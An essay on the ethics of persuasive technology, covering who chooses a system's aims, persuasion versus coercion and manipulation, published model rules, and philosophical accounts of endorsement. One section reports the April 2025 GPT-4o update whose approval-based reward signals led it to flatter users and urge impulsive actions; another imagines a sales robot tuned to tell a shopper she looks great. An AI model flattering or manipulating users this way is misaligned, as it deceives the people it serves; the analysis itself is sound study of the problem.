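# Who decides what a persuasive machine should make people do: legitimate aims and voluntary influence

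## What a persuasive machine is and what is in dispute

Persuasive technology usually means interactive systems built to change what users think or do. *Persuasive Technologies and the Right to Mental Liberty*, by Ligthart, Meynen and Douglas, gives everyday examples, such as a fork that tracks how a person eats, to get them to eat more slowly, and a car display that shows green leaves, to get the driver to use less fuel. A phone app called Sobriety Counter shows people how much money they save by not drinking. Somebody decided in advance what each of these should encourage, and the user may not have wanted the same thing. Designers and philosophers have argued since the late 1990s about who is entitled to make that decision and how far a machine may go in carrying it out.

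BJ Fogg, a behavioural psychologist at Stanford University, proposed the field's first name, captology, at a computing conference in 1997. In *Captology*, Fogg (1997) formed the word from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies" and imagined products such as a pocket organiser that motivates students to use their money wisely. A year later, in *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) defined a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviours.

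The word "attempts" makes intent part of the definition. *Persuasive Technology*, the 2003 book in which Fogg gave the field its standard definition, explains this in a section headed "Persuasion Is Based on Intentions, Not Outcomes". Fogg's example is a rainstorm, which makes people buy umbrellas but doesn't persuade them, because nobody meant it to. On this view computers have no intentions of their own, so the intent has to come from the people who create the technology, give it to others, or use it to change themselves. The fork is therefore a persuasive technology even if it changes nobody's behaviour. The car is not one, because although cars and motorways led millions of people to live in suburbs and drive to work, nobody invented them for that purpose. The leaf display on the dashboard does count, because someone put it there to change how the driver drives.

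The word "interactive" distinguishes these systems from billboards. A billboard is also meant to persuade, but it shows every driver the same poster, whatever the driver does. The fork responds to how a particular person is eating a particular meal. Systems that build profiles of their users differ from billboards even more. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, borrows an example from Daniel Susser, who writes on the ethics of technology. A cafeteria owner who puts the salad in front of the dessert does so for every customer, whereas a website can arrange its options differently for each visitor.

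### Method, target change and final end

People who say they agree or disagree with a persuasive machine may mean different things. *Toward a Philosophy and Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Smids, 2011), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, helps sort these meanings out by distinguishing the method of persuasion, the target change (what the system tries to get the user to do or think), and the final end that the change serves.

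Whenever a user selects 60 degrees on a washing machine with a built-in energy adviser, the display shows how much electricity a 30-degree wash would save, and it praises her if she switches. The figures and the praise are the method. Washing at 30 degrees is the target change, or target behaviour, and saving energy is the final end.

She can accept any of these and reject another. She might care about saving energy but want the sheets washed hot because her child is sick, in which case she accepts the final end and refuses the target behaviour. She might be happy to wash at 30 degrees to save energy but find the praise insulting, in which case she objects only to the method. Or she may wash at 30 degrees to lower her bill and have no interest in the climate goals of the electricity company that subsidised the machine. She and the company then want the same behaviour for different reasons,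 and they agree only as long as both reasons favour that behaviour. If the company later reprogrammes the adviser to push washing at night, when demand is low, and she pays the same price at every hour, the change will not lower her bill.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Most of the field's vocabulary concerns the method of influence. In ordinary usage and in most of this literature, persuasion means trying to change someone's attitudes or behaviour while leaving the decision with them. In a thesis, Smids tries to define "leaving the decision with them" using the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people respond to a message by two routes. On the central route they weigh the reasons, and on the peripheral route they go by cues such as emotion or the look of the source. Smids holds that persuasion must leave the central route open, even if the person in fact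 takes the peripheral one. This test is fairly generous, since it allows praise and friendly faces as long as the user could still stop and think.

*The voluntariness of persuasive technology* (Smids, 2012) defines coercion as control by force or credible threat. Speed-limit systems in cars illustrate the difference between coercion and persuasion. One version only warns the driver. Another pushes back through the accelerator pedal, but the driver can override it at any time. A third uses satellite positioning to cap the car's speed at the legal maximum, and the driver cannot override it. All three have the same target behaviour and the same final end. Smids classes the third as coercion by direct force, and Ligthart and colleagues count the first two as persuasive because the driver keeps ultimate control.

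Manipulation is harder to define. Smids describes it as influence that users are unaware of and cannot control, and counts deception, meaning control by false or incomplete information, as one form of it. Other writers do not require the influence to be hidden. Among the definitions that Faraoni collects, T. M. Wilkinson's describes manipulation as influence that "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities", while Susser and colleagues, writing about manipulation online, do require hidden influence. An app that openly plays on a user's fear of growing old could be manipulative in Wilkinson's sense but not in Susser's. Which definition is right affects when an influence counts as voluntary, but any of them is enough to explain why the definition of persuasive technology came to be disputed.

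### The dispute over the definition

In *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg defined persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviours "without using coercion or deception", and added that persuasion implies voluntary change. The book gives the example of a web banner that reports a false emergency, such as a computer running out of resources, to make people click. The banner may well change what people do, but Fogg's definition excludes it because it deceives them. Smids found that this definition had become more or less standard by 2012. Some later writers exclude more. Ligthart and colleagues, for example, also rule out hypnosis, indoctrination and anything that acts directly on the brain.

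The definition of persuasive technology did not exclude deception at first. The 1998 paper includes a table of persuasive technologies that Fogg considered ethically questionable. One is a program that seems to require users to register with the company before it will install, then automatically dials the company and passes on personal information. That looks like deception, so the program would not count as persuasive technology under the 2003 definition, though it did in 1998. The earlier paper told designers to avoid deception as an ethical demand on their work, and the 2003 definition made the absence of deception part of what the term meant.

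If persuasion is voluntary by definition, then calling a system persuasive implies that its users change voluntarily, possibly before anyone has checked whether they do. Smids points out that defining a technology as voluntary does not make it so, and gives the example of the seat-belt alarm. Some writers had described the lights and noises that start when a driver leaves the belt undone as persuasive technology. Smids argues that the alarm is coercive for many drivers, because the noise is close to unbearable and the driver cannot turn it off. An alarm that stopped after a few seconds would remind drivers and then leave them to decide.

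One response, which Smids defends, is to keep the strict definition and enforce it. If a system turns out not to rely on voluntary change, nobody should call it persuasive, or sell or promote it as such. Smids applies this even to research that the researchers call persuasion, such as experiments with feedback flashed too briefly for people to notice. On this view, "unconscious persuasion" is a contradiction in terms. Some situations might justify the technique, but calling it persuasion would damage public trust in the whole field.

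In *Coercion and Deception in Persuasive Technologies* (2018), Timotheus Kampik, Juan Carlos Nieves and Helena Lindgren found coercion and deception in popular apps and argued instead that the definition should cover such systems. Their new definition, as Faraoni quotes it, includes any information system that "proactively affects human behavior", whether for or against the users' interests. Faraoni adopts the idea but restores attitudes to the definition alongside behaviour.

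Both responses have merit. The strict definition gives designers a standard they can fail to meet, and it stops companies from using a respectable word for a disreputable product. But it also excludes the worst systems from the subject. Fogg's book acknowledges this by treating computer-based coercion and deception as separate topics that captology does not cover. Smids also observes that the same device may coerce one user while another resists it, which makes voluntariness a sensible way to describe a device's effect on a person but a strange way to classify the device. Under the strict definition, the same model of seat-belt alarm would be a persuasive technology in one car and a coercive technology in another, depending on how well each driver tolerates noise.

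Kampik and colleagues avoid this, since a system falls under their definition whether it helps its users or harms them. But their definition no longer mentions design or intent, and "proactively" is a weak substitute. Read literally, it could include software that changes people's habits as an unplanned side effect, in which case there may be nobody who chose the behaviour and could answer for it. The most useful definition is probably a mixture, close to Fogg's from 1998: a persuasive technology is an interactive system that someone designs or deploys to change attitudes or behaviour. Whether the change is voluntary then has to be established for each system and each user.

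*The definition of persuasive technology* (2009) defends a rival definition that does not depend on coercion. Under this definition, persuasive technology delivers information in an attempt to induce belief in some proposition and, as a result, action. The definition fits the washing machine's electricity figures well, but it fits another entry in Fogg's 1998 table less well. That entry is a slot machine that uses animation and narration to make gambling more compelling, which it can do without convincing the gambler of anything.

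### The people involved and three questions about them

The same table describes a system that monitors whether restaurant employees wash their hands after using the toilet. It is a useful example because a different person fills each role. The designer is the engineer who built the system and chose how it would influence people. The provider is the restaurant's owner, who introduced it. The users are the employees, whose behaviour it is meant to change. The customers never use the system but benefit if it works, and they represent everyone else whom a persuasive machine affects. Fogg judges that the customers gain and the employees lose some privacy and trust, though he admits that such judgments are highly subjective.

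One person or firm often fills several roles. A company that makes a game and sells it directly is both designer and provider, and someone who buys a calorie counter to change her own eating is in effect her own provider. She has at least chosen the aim, which the restaurant's employees did not.

We can ask whose aim a persuasive machine serves, whether that aim is justified, and whether the machine's influence on the user is voluntary. These questions need separate answers, because a machine can pursue a justified aim through influence that isn't voluntary, and a user can willingly accept influence that serves an unjustified aim.

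The restaurant chooses the aim of the hand-washing monitor, and that aim is easy to justify because dirty hands can make customers ill. But an employee who washes only because the system reports to someone who can sack her is responding to a threat. Now suppose a householder buys a heating control to use less energy, and it works by flashing messages too briefly for her to see. The aim is good and it is her own, but on Smids's account the influence is still not voluntary. Even if the manufacturer has told her about the messages, she cannot recognise one when it comes, so she cannot decide how to respond. Smids holds that people have a basic right against such influence, which a good aim does not by itself override.

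A burglar who sets a habit-tracking app to remind him to practise picking locks every evening has chosen the aim and responds to the reminders voluntarily, but that does not justify the aim. Influence can also be voluntary when someone else sets the aim. Spahn's *Persuasive technology and social values* describes persuasive technology as a way to motivate people to realise social values such as sustainability, even when these conflict with their private interests. A digital energy adviser that does this with accurate figures may lead someone to accept a colder living room for an aim that was not her own. If she weighed the figures and could have ignored them, her change was voluntary, whatever one thinks of the people who set the aim.

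The question about voluntariness also has two parts: whether people are free to refuse a machine, and whether they are free in how they respond to it. Ligthart and colleagues compare the use of persuasive technology on criminal offenders with an anger management course. A court can order someone to attend under threat of punishment, but the course itself may use no coercion. The reverse happens when a driver freely buys a car and then finds that the seat-belt alarm will not stop.

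## How the target behaviour gets chosen

A carmaker chooses the target behaviour of a seat-belt alarm before the driver buys the car, so she has no say in it. With other machines, the employer or parent who provides the machine chooses later, or the user chooses for herself. Some machines steer people towards behaviour that nobody chose.

### Fogg's three sources of intent

Fogg's 1998 paper sorts persuasive computers by who intends the persuasion. Intent is endogenous when a designer or producer creates the technology to persuade its users. Fogg's example is the Health Hero video game series, whose makers wanted children to develop good health habits. Intent is exogenous when one person provides a technology to try to change another, as when a mother gives her son a Palm Pilot, an early pocket organiser, hoping he will become more organised. Intent is autogenous when people adopt a technology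 to change themselves, as when a dieter buys a calorie counter.

The Palm Pilot is the most instructive of these examples because its manufacturer need not have cared about the son's habits. The device stores appointments for anyone, and it is persuasive in this household because of what the mother hopes it will do. Fogg's paper describes a similar case, in which a parent uses a home video game system in the hope that her family will talk to each other more and watch less television. In both cases a parent chose the target behaviour after the designers had finished, so inspecting the organiser or the console would not reveal it.

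Fogg concedes that the categories are imprecise and can overlap. If a father buys a Health Hero game for his daughter, he adds his intent to the maker's, and if she comes to want better habits and keeps playing for that reason, she adds her own. These intents can also differ, as when the father mainly wants her to eat breakfast but the game rewards something else. Fogg also warns that inferring intentions is "tricky business", since people both imagine intent and overlook it.

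The vocabulary can differ in newer work. *Behavior change beyond intervention* (Kaptelinin, Kilic and Lindgren, 2026) uses "endogenous" for change that the person drives herself, which is close to what Fogg called autogenous. It uses "exogenous" for change driven by outsiders such as healthcare professionals, and a separate word for the intent of technology designers.

| Whose intent it is | Fogg's term | Term in Kaptelinin and colleagues |
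| --- | --- | --- |
| The person whose behaviour is to change | autogenous | endogenous |
| The designer of the technology | endogenous | augmentative |
| Someone else, such as a parent or a clinic | exogenous | exogenous |

Kaptelinin and colleagues, summarising Fogg, also describe exogenous intent as coming from "the environment". Fogg himself refers to people who distribute a technology or give others access to it. The difference matters because only people can be asked to justify their aims. Fogg's usage is still current. For example, *Systemic Digital Exploitation and Counteractive Persuasive Technologies* (Kronhardt and Gerken, 2026) applies Fogg's three terms for intent to creators, distributors and users.

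Kaptelinin and colleagues put the person at the centre because patients have to change their behaviour themselves. Healthcare calls its efforts to change behaviour "interventions", which suggests that experts decide on a treatment and patients carry it out. That fits surgery, where the patient may be unconscious, much better than exercise or diet, where the patient decides how to make the change, or whether to make it at all. They cite research on digital tools for managing diabetes, which found that people may depart from medical recommendations when using the tools because they need some autonomy. So a clinic can choose a target behaviour and later find that its patients have substituted another.

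### Motivation and intent

We may know who supplied the target behaviour without knowing why they wanted it. The ethical literature on persuasive technology distinguishes a persuader's intent (what they are trying to get someone to do) from their motivation (why they are trying). Suppose three people try to persuade a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. The first wants the stranger to have a better life. The second needs to bring in more money for the family farm. The third secretly hopes the stranger will eat bad fruit and get sick. All three have the same intent, and for a while the stranger might hear the same advice from each of them.

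Motivation is close to what the previous section called the final end, but it belongs to a person rather than to the system. A programmer may care only about the fee for building an app whose final end is children's health. A city may commission a cycling app to reduce traffic, while the official who signs the contract hopes for a promotion.

Even when the advice is the same, a persuader's motivation matters to the stranger, mainly because it gives some idea of what the persuader will do when circumstances change. If the stranger is allergic to strawberries, the first persuader will stop recommending them and the third will be pleased. The farmer will probably stop too, but may still recommend the farm's own carrots when the shop's are cheaper and just as good.

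Fogg's 1998 paper describes 5-A-Day Adventures, a CD-ROM for children from the fruit company Dole, in which a character called HB encourages them to eat more fruit and vegetables and praises them when they do. There is nothing wrong with a fruit company wanting children to eat fruit, but a parent might still want to know whether HB also encourages them to eat fruit that doesn't come from Dole, such as apples from the garden.

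The same gap can do more harm when money is involved. The makers of home finance software that persuades users to invest in shares might have a deal with certain companies to push their shares. The user wants her savings to grow and assumes the software was built for that. In *How to Achieve Ethical Persuasive Design*, a literature review with 20 interviews, Benner, Schöbel and colleagues (2022) warn that persuasive design can steer people towards a third party's goals in this way. The three fruit persuaders all wanted the stranger to eat fruit, but a third party who pays for influence can change the target behaviour itself, from investing in shares to investing in that party's shares.

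### One conversation in a clothing shop

A standard example in the literature on persuasive robots is a robot that works as a clerk in a clothing shop. It is a good case for seeing how many aims can be present in one short exchange. Suppose a shopper comes in for a white shirt to wear to a job interview. The parties want roughly the following:

- The shopper wants one shirt that fits, for under 40 euros, and she wants to be out of the shop in ten minutes.
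- The shop wants a sale, preferably a large one. It would like to clear last season's stock, and it wants her to come back.
- The robot's manufacturer wants the shop to renew its contract and other shops to sign up, so it wants results that it can count, such as sales per conversation.
- Society at large has an interest in honest trading and in fewer clothes thrown away unworn, although a town council worried about its high street might be glad to see her buy two shirts.

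Nobody has reason to object when the robot asks the customer for her size and fetches a shirt. If the shirt is tight across the shoulders, she would want the robot to tell her. The shop probably would too, because customers tend to return shirts that don't fit and may not shop there again. But if the manufacturer has tuned the robot to maximise sales at the till, without counting returns, the robot will do better on that measure by telling her she looks great.

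The robot then offers a second shirt at half price. The shop and the manufacturer both gain if she takes it. She gains only if she needs another shirt, and if she doesn't, it may end up as waste. Finally, the robot asks for her email address, which is useful to the shop but, as far as the interview goes, not to her.

The manufacturer will have written the robot's default script, and the shop will have adjusted it. The shopper can turn down each suggestion, but she is unlikely to know the aim behind it. The robot might offer to show her something in blue because blue would suit her, or because the blue shirts aren't selling. A human clerk's aims can be just as hard to read, but a clerk can feel embarrassed about steering her towards unsold stock and show her the white shirts too.

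*Should Social Robots in Retail Manipulate Customers?* (2022) describes social robots that already work in shops and malls, where they greet customers, inform and advise them, and persuade them to buy. It also says that human salespeople often know their products well and rely on giving competent and honest advice. The question in its title concerns the method more than the aim. Someone can object to a robot manipulating customers without objecting to it selling shirts, since everyone who walks into a shop knows the staff are there to sell.

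### Targets in published designs

In research on persuasive technology, the designer usually starts from a social problem. Fogg's paper describes how he and his students looked for projects by drawing up a long list of widespread social and personal problems, which they grouped under headings such as safety, the environment and personal management. The list included wearing bicycle helmets, recycling, study habits and personal finance. As an example, Fogg picks paper recycling in an organisation and suggests a bin that weighs the paper and calculates how many trees it has saved, or one that displays a tree growing as the bin fills. These are sensible problems, but the designer chooses an issue and then applies Fogg's frameworks to it, and neither step involves consulting the people who will use the bin.

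*Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) audited 134 interactive systems that had appeared between 1996 and 2026 at venues of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. It assessed how far the systems help people to reflect at a pace they control, and sorted them into eleven design traditions. Twenty belonged to persuasive technology, and these tried to get people to exercise, save water and energy, waste less, or drink enough water at work.

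Akhtar chose the systems by hand, drawing on personal knowledge of the field, the reference lists of major works and reviews, and the references of systems already in the collection. The selection favoured widely cited designs, so proportions among the 20 persuasive systems are weak evidence about the commercial apps on most people's phones.

Two coders scored every system 0, 1 or 2 on each of seven qualities, for a maximum of 14. One quality was whether people control the pace of the interaction. Another was whether the system lets them interpret their own experience or judges it for them, for example with a score or a missed goal. Persuasive systems had the lowest average of the eleven traditions, at 3.8, just below systems for human-AI interaction, at 3.9. Slow and experience-centred design, a tradition of deliberately unhurried objects, had the highest, at 8.8. The scale measures support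 for reflection, and Akhtar notes that a persuasive system can serve its purpose extremely well and still score low.

In 11 of the 20 persuasive systems, the system or its designer started and timed essentially all of the interaction. This count is uncertain because the two coders, before comparing notes, agreed on who set the pace in only 62% of the 134 systems (kappa = 0.43, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They mostly disagreed about when to call the pace "shared". Akhtar then tightened that rule and made the final decisions.

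Setting the pace is also different from setting the target. A woman who has chosen her own step goal may be happy to let her watch control the timing of its reminders. Akhtar writes that in persuasive systems success "is defined by a target behavior chosen by the designer". This is a summary of the tradition rather than a count, since the coders never scored who had chosen the target. One of the scores gives it some indirect support, as 13 of the 20 systems got zero for leaving interpretation to the user. The support is indirect because a progress bar scores zero even when the user picked the goal herself.

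Akhtar proposes replacing target behaviours with questions that let people choose their own direction. An energy adviser built this way might ask the householder what she wants from her washing machine and work from her answer. This would be more respectful of her, but it might well save less electricity. An electricity company that had subsidised the machine to cut demand would then have to decide how much choice to give her.

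### Targets that come from a measure

Instead of picking the target behaviour, a designer can pick a measure and let software find which behaviour raises it. For example, a news app might count clicks and automatically show more of whatever people click on. If frightening headlines attract more clicks, the app will fill up with them and readers will spend their time on them. Nobody at the publisher has to plan this, because the software is set up to show whatever gets clicks.

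People can do something similar to themselves. Kronhardt and Gerken describe "number fishing" among users of fitness trackers, who walk in circles at home just to trigger the tracker's rewards. They presumably bought the tracker for their health, but the step count, which was supposed to stand for health, became their goal.

The best-documented case in conversational AI is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within a few days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such an update works. The company starts with a model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.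 The signals assess, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people and, more worryingly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

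Approval ratings could lead there because people often rate a reply before they know how its advice turned out. Suppose someone tells the chatbot at midnight that she is about to resign by email. A reply that calls this brave will probably earn a thumbs-up. A reply that suggests sleeping on it may earn a thumbs-down, even if she would be grateful for it the next morning. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the episode, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a small shift in how it responded could matter a great deal.

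OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. The company tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The standard behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

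This is OpenAI's own account, and it has limits as evidence. The company changed several things at once and did not say how much the thumbs data alone contributed. It described what the model said to people but did not report how many acted on it. Still, the episode is a clear example of a system acquiring an aim that its developer had explicitly rejected. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

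Nobody at OpenAI wrote down sycophancy as a goal, but people there chose the reward signals and how much each should count, and others decided to release the model despite the testers' doubts. They can be held responsible for those decisions. From the Sunday onwards, the company also knew what the model was doing, so leaving it running would have meant choosing the flattery. Defining persuasive technology by intent still works for systems like this one, as long as we look for intent in the measures the company chooses and in how it responds to the results.

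Users also helped choose the behaviour. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rated a single reply, but OpenAI used many of these ratings to train a model that everyone used. The woman who enjoyed being called brave did not know she was helping to decide how ChatGPT would answer a stranger in a manic episode.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose among several default personalities. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release and treat behavioural problems as grounds for holding a model back. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up, but a system that changes what its users like can still score well on it by making them easier to satisfy. Letting testers stop a release when something feels off seems the more useful lesson, because it does not depend on having found the right metric.

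### Published rules for general-purpose models

The clothing-shop robot has one job, but a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude may be a maths tutor for one business and a sales assistant for the next, so the company that makes it cannot choose a single target behaviour in advance. Both companies publish rules about whose instructions the model should follow when instructions conflict. The previous section called the business that builds on a model the provider. OpenAI calls this business a developer, and Anthropic calls it an operator.

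OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, businesses direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within whatever room is left.

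OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that every policy in the Spec and every instruction the model receives has a level of authority. When two of them conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. A fairly small set of hard rules is at the top, and neither businesses nor users can override them, so the model should refuse if a user asks for help making a bomb. Below them is a larger set of defaults, many of which can be changed on request. For instance, the model shouldn't abuse people by default, but if a user asks it to roast him, it generally should.

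The March explanation describes an earlier version of the Spec, but it is probably still broadly accurate. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

For a shopper talking to a shop's chatbot, a lot depends on whether a protection is a hard rule or a default. The shop cannot lift a hard rule in its instructions, but the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that users or businesses can override the lowest level of defaults. Honesty and human agency are among the five values of the current Spec, which counts against a sales script that tricks the shopper into buying the more expensive shirt. But she can't tell from a value alone whether the shop could instruct the model to set it aside, because that depends on its level of authority.

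*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training. Its listed authors include several Claude models, so the machine had some part in writing down the aims it would serve. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* names three "principals" whom Claude should help: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. It says the constitution offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Anthropic may also issue more specific guidelines, for example on medical advice, but these should never conflict with the constitution.

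In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, a University of Oxford page, Shany credits Anthropic with including things in the constitution that a company might find uncomfortable to discuss in public. One of them, on Shany's reading, is that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. But Shany complains that the section on Anthropic's further guidelines is brief and abstract, and that it is unclear what sources those guidelines draw on or how they rank against each other.

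Fogg's three sources of intent have in effect become a ranking, written by the companies that design the models. The designer's intent comes first, then the provider's, then the user's. There are good reasons for some such order. A user shouldn't get instructions for building a bomb just by asking, and a school that deploys an AI tutor has reason to stop it from doing pupils' homework. But users often can't know what the provider has told the model to aim at. The ranking protects them from the provider only where the designer has chosen to, much as shoppers depend on the robot's manufacturer to rule out certain tricks before the shop gets it.

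Training may also produce behaviour that differs from the published rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the October update, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in live use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A business that has read the Spec and a user who trusts it may both find the model pursuing an aim that neither they nor OpenAI deliberately gave it.

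## What it means for a user to endorse the machine's aim

To endorse a machine's aim is to accept it, on reflection, as one's own. People sometimes come to endorse an aim that someone else gave the machine, or turn against one they gave it themselves. Installing an app is some evidence that a person endorses its aim, but people also install apps because they are curious or because a doctor told them to.

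Suppose a smoker named Daniel installs an app to help him quit. He enters the times at which he usually smokes, and shortly before each one the app sends him a message that includes how much money he has saved so far. For two weeks he is glad of the messages. Then one arrives just as a friend offers him a cigarette outside a pub, and he swears at his phone. Whether he still endorses quitting depends on what endorsement requires. The main accounts of endorsement come from philosophers who study autonomy, the capacity to govern one's life by desires and values that are in some sense one's own.

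### Frankfurt's higher-order desires

In the 1970s the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. Outside the pub, Daniel wants to smoke and wants to stay off cigarettes. These are first-order desires, because they are about what to do. If he also wants to act on the desire to stay off cigarettes, he has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* summarises this view, a person acts autonomously when they act on a first-order desire that they endorse through a second-order volition. On this view, it doesn't matter where either desire came from.

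Frankfurt distinguishes three kinds of drug addict, and Daniel could resemble any of them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* describes an unwilling addict, who wants not to want the drug but whose craving is too strong. If Daniel takes the cigarette while wishing he could refuse it, he is in the same position and still endorses quitting. A "wanton" has no preference about which of his desires wins. Daniel would be one if he had stopped caring whether he was a smoker. A willing addict is happy to have his craving. Scanlon explains that Frankfurt holds this addict morally responsible for taking the drug, although it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on. If Daniel has decided that he likes being a smoker, he no longer endorses quitting, and the app is now working against him.

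So we can infer very little from his swearing alone. He may still endorse the aim and object only to the method, because he finds the messages badly timed or smug.

The standard objection to Frankfurt is that a desire gains no special authority by being about another desire. Suppose Daniel wants his desire to quit to prevail only because he craves his father-in-law's approval, a craving he wishes he didn't have. If his second-order volition needs a third-order desire to back it, that desire will need a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series with a "decisive commitment" to one of his desires. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that stopping there is arbitrary. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his first answer was "terribly obscure".

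His second answer was that a commitment is decisive when the person makes it wholeheartedly and has no reason to go on deliberating. He compared this to checking a sum. Someone who is satisfied after checking can stop without being arbitrary, even though the answer may still be wrong.

This seems a good reply to the regress, but it makes endorsement rarer than it first appeared. Daniel could decide to quit smoking and still have a sensible reservation, because cigarette breaks may be the only time he talks to his brother. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Edwina Barvosa-Carter's argument that some ambivalence is inescapable, especially for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. More ordinary aims can conflict too. Kaptelinin and colleagues mention a study in which people with an explicit goal of saving energy often found that it conflicted with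 their other goals.

The meaning of "identifying" with a desire is also unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that it can mean merely admitting that a desire is part of oneself, which an addict can do about his addiction. It can also mean approving of the desire, but people don't fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs.

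It may be better to treat endorsement as a matter of degree, as in self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. Kaptelinin and colleagues describe its scale, which runs from external through introjected and identified to integrated regulation. Daniel's motivation would be external if he stayed off cigarettes only because his employer fined him for smoking, and introjected if he did so to avoid feeling guilty. It would be identified if he valued his health and saw quitting as a way to protect it, and integrated once not smoking fitted with his other values. An app that shamed him could keep him off cigarettes for months while his motivation remained introjected.

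### Dworkin's requirement of independence

Hypnosis is a problem for Frankfurt's account because the account sets no conditions on where desires come from. Suppose Daniel's employer, tired of smoking breaks, pays a hypnotist to plant the wish to quit during a staff relaxation class. Daniel now wants to quit, wants that desire to guide what he does, and has no reservations. He meets Frankfurt's conditions, yet most people would hesitate to call the aim his own.

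Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory in the same decade, added a requirement that deals with this, which he calls procedural independence. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and the process of identification meets certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his explanation that nothing may make the process "in some way alien to the individual". The hypnotised Daniel fails this requirement, but he would probably pass if he had instead made up his mind after a talk with his doctor.

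It is hard to say which influences are alien. Daniel's wish to quit may come partly from a price rise, his daughter crying about his smoking, and the photograph of a diseased lung on the packet, which somebody chose because it was frightening. If an influence is alien only when Daniel would not endorse it, we need to know what makes that further endorsement his own, and the regress starts again. Vice also argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and are still clearly not autonomous.

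Dworkin revised his theory, partly in response to objections about identification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he dropped the explicit requirement that people identify with their desires, and required instead that they be able to ask whether they do. Daniel may meet this standard on Friday night if the unwelcome message makes him ask whether he still wants to quit. But the revised theory is about Daniel's abilities, so it doesn't settle whether he endorses this particular aim, which the maker of the app would need to know.

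Dworkin's requirement also leaves people free to follow orders. Daniel could decide, after careful thought, to do whatever the app tells him about cigarettes. Some philosophers think autonomy also requires that other people not constrain how a person forms desires and plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such a requirement could reserve autonomy for ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable. It might also count a smoker as lacking autonomy if he asks his wife to hide his cigarettes, which seems a sensible thing for a self-governing smoker to do.

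### Christman's test of history

John Christman, another American philosopher, tries to say which histories are acceptable by asking what the person would think of them. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman (1991) set out in *Autonomy and Personal History*. Put a little more simply, a desire is a person's own if:

- the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
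- this lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- the reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose Daniel started smoking at fifteen because older boys laughed at him when he refused. Had he understood what was happening, he might well have resisted. He came to want to quit because his daughter was worried about him, and he probably would not have resisted that influence, since he thinks a father should listen to such worries. Christman's test therefore gives a reason to side with the desire to quit, while Frankfurt's only identifies which desire Daniel currently endorses.

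We can apply the same test to his resentment. If Daniel learned that his anger on Friday was mostly nicotine withdrawal, he might disown it. But if it had built up because the app kept interrupting his evenings with his brother, he would probably stand by it.

The employer's hypnotist still fails this test, but one Daniel books himself may pass. Christman argues that however strange a way of forming desires is, someone could autonomously want their desires formed that way.

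One objection to the test is that people can welcome a desire and hate how they got it. Daniel's wife might have frightened him into wanting to quit with a fake X-ray. He could be furious about the lie, and would have resisted it, but still be glad to want to quit. The 1991 conditions imply that the desire is not his own, which seems wrong. Christman's later work uses a condition of "non-alienation", which *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) discusses. Roughly, the desire is Daniel's own if he would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on where it came from, so it can be his own even if he condemns the lie.

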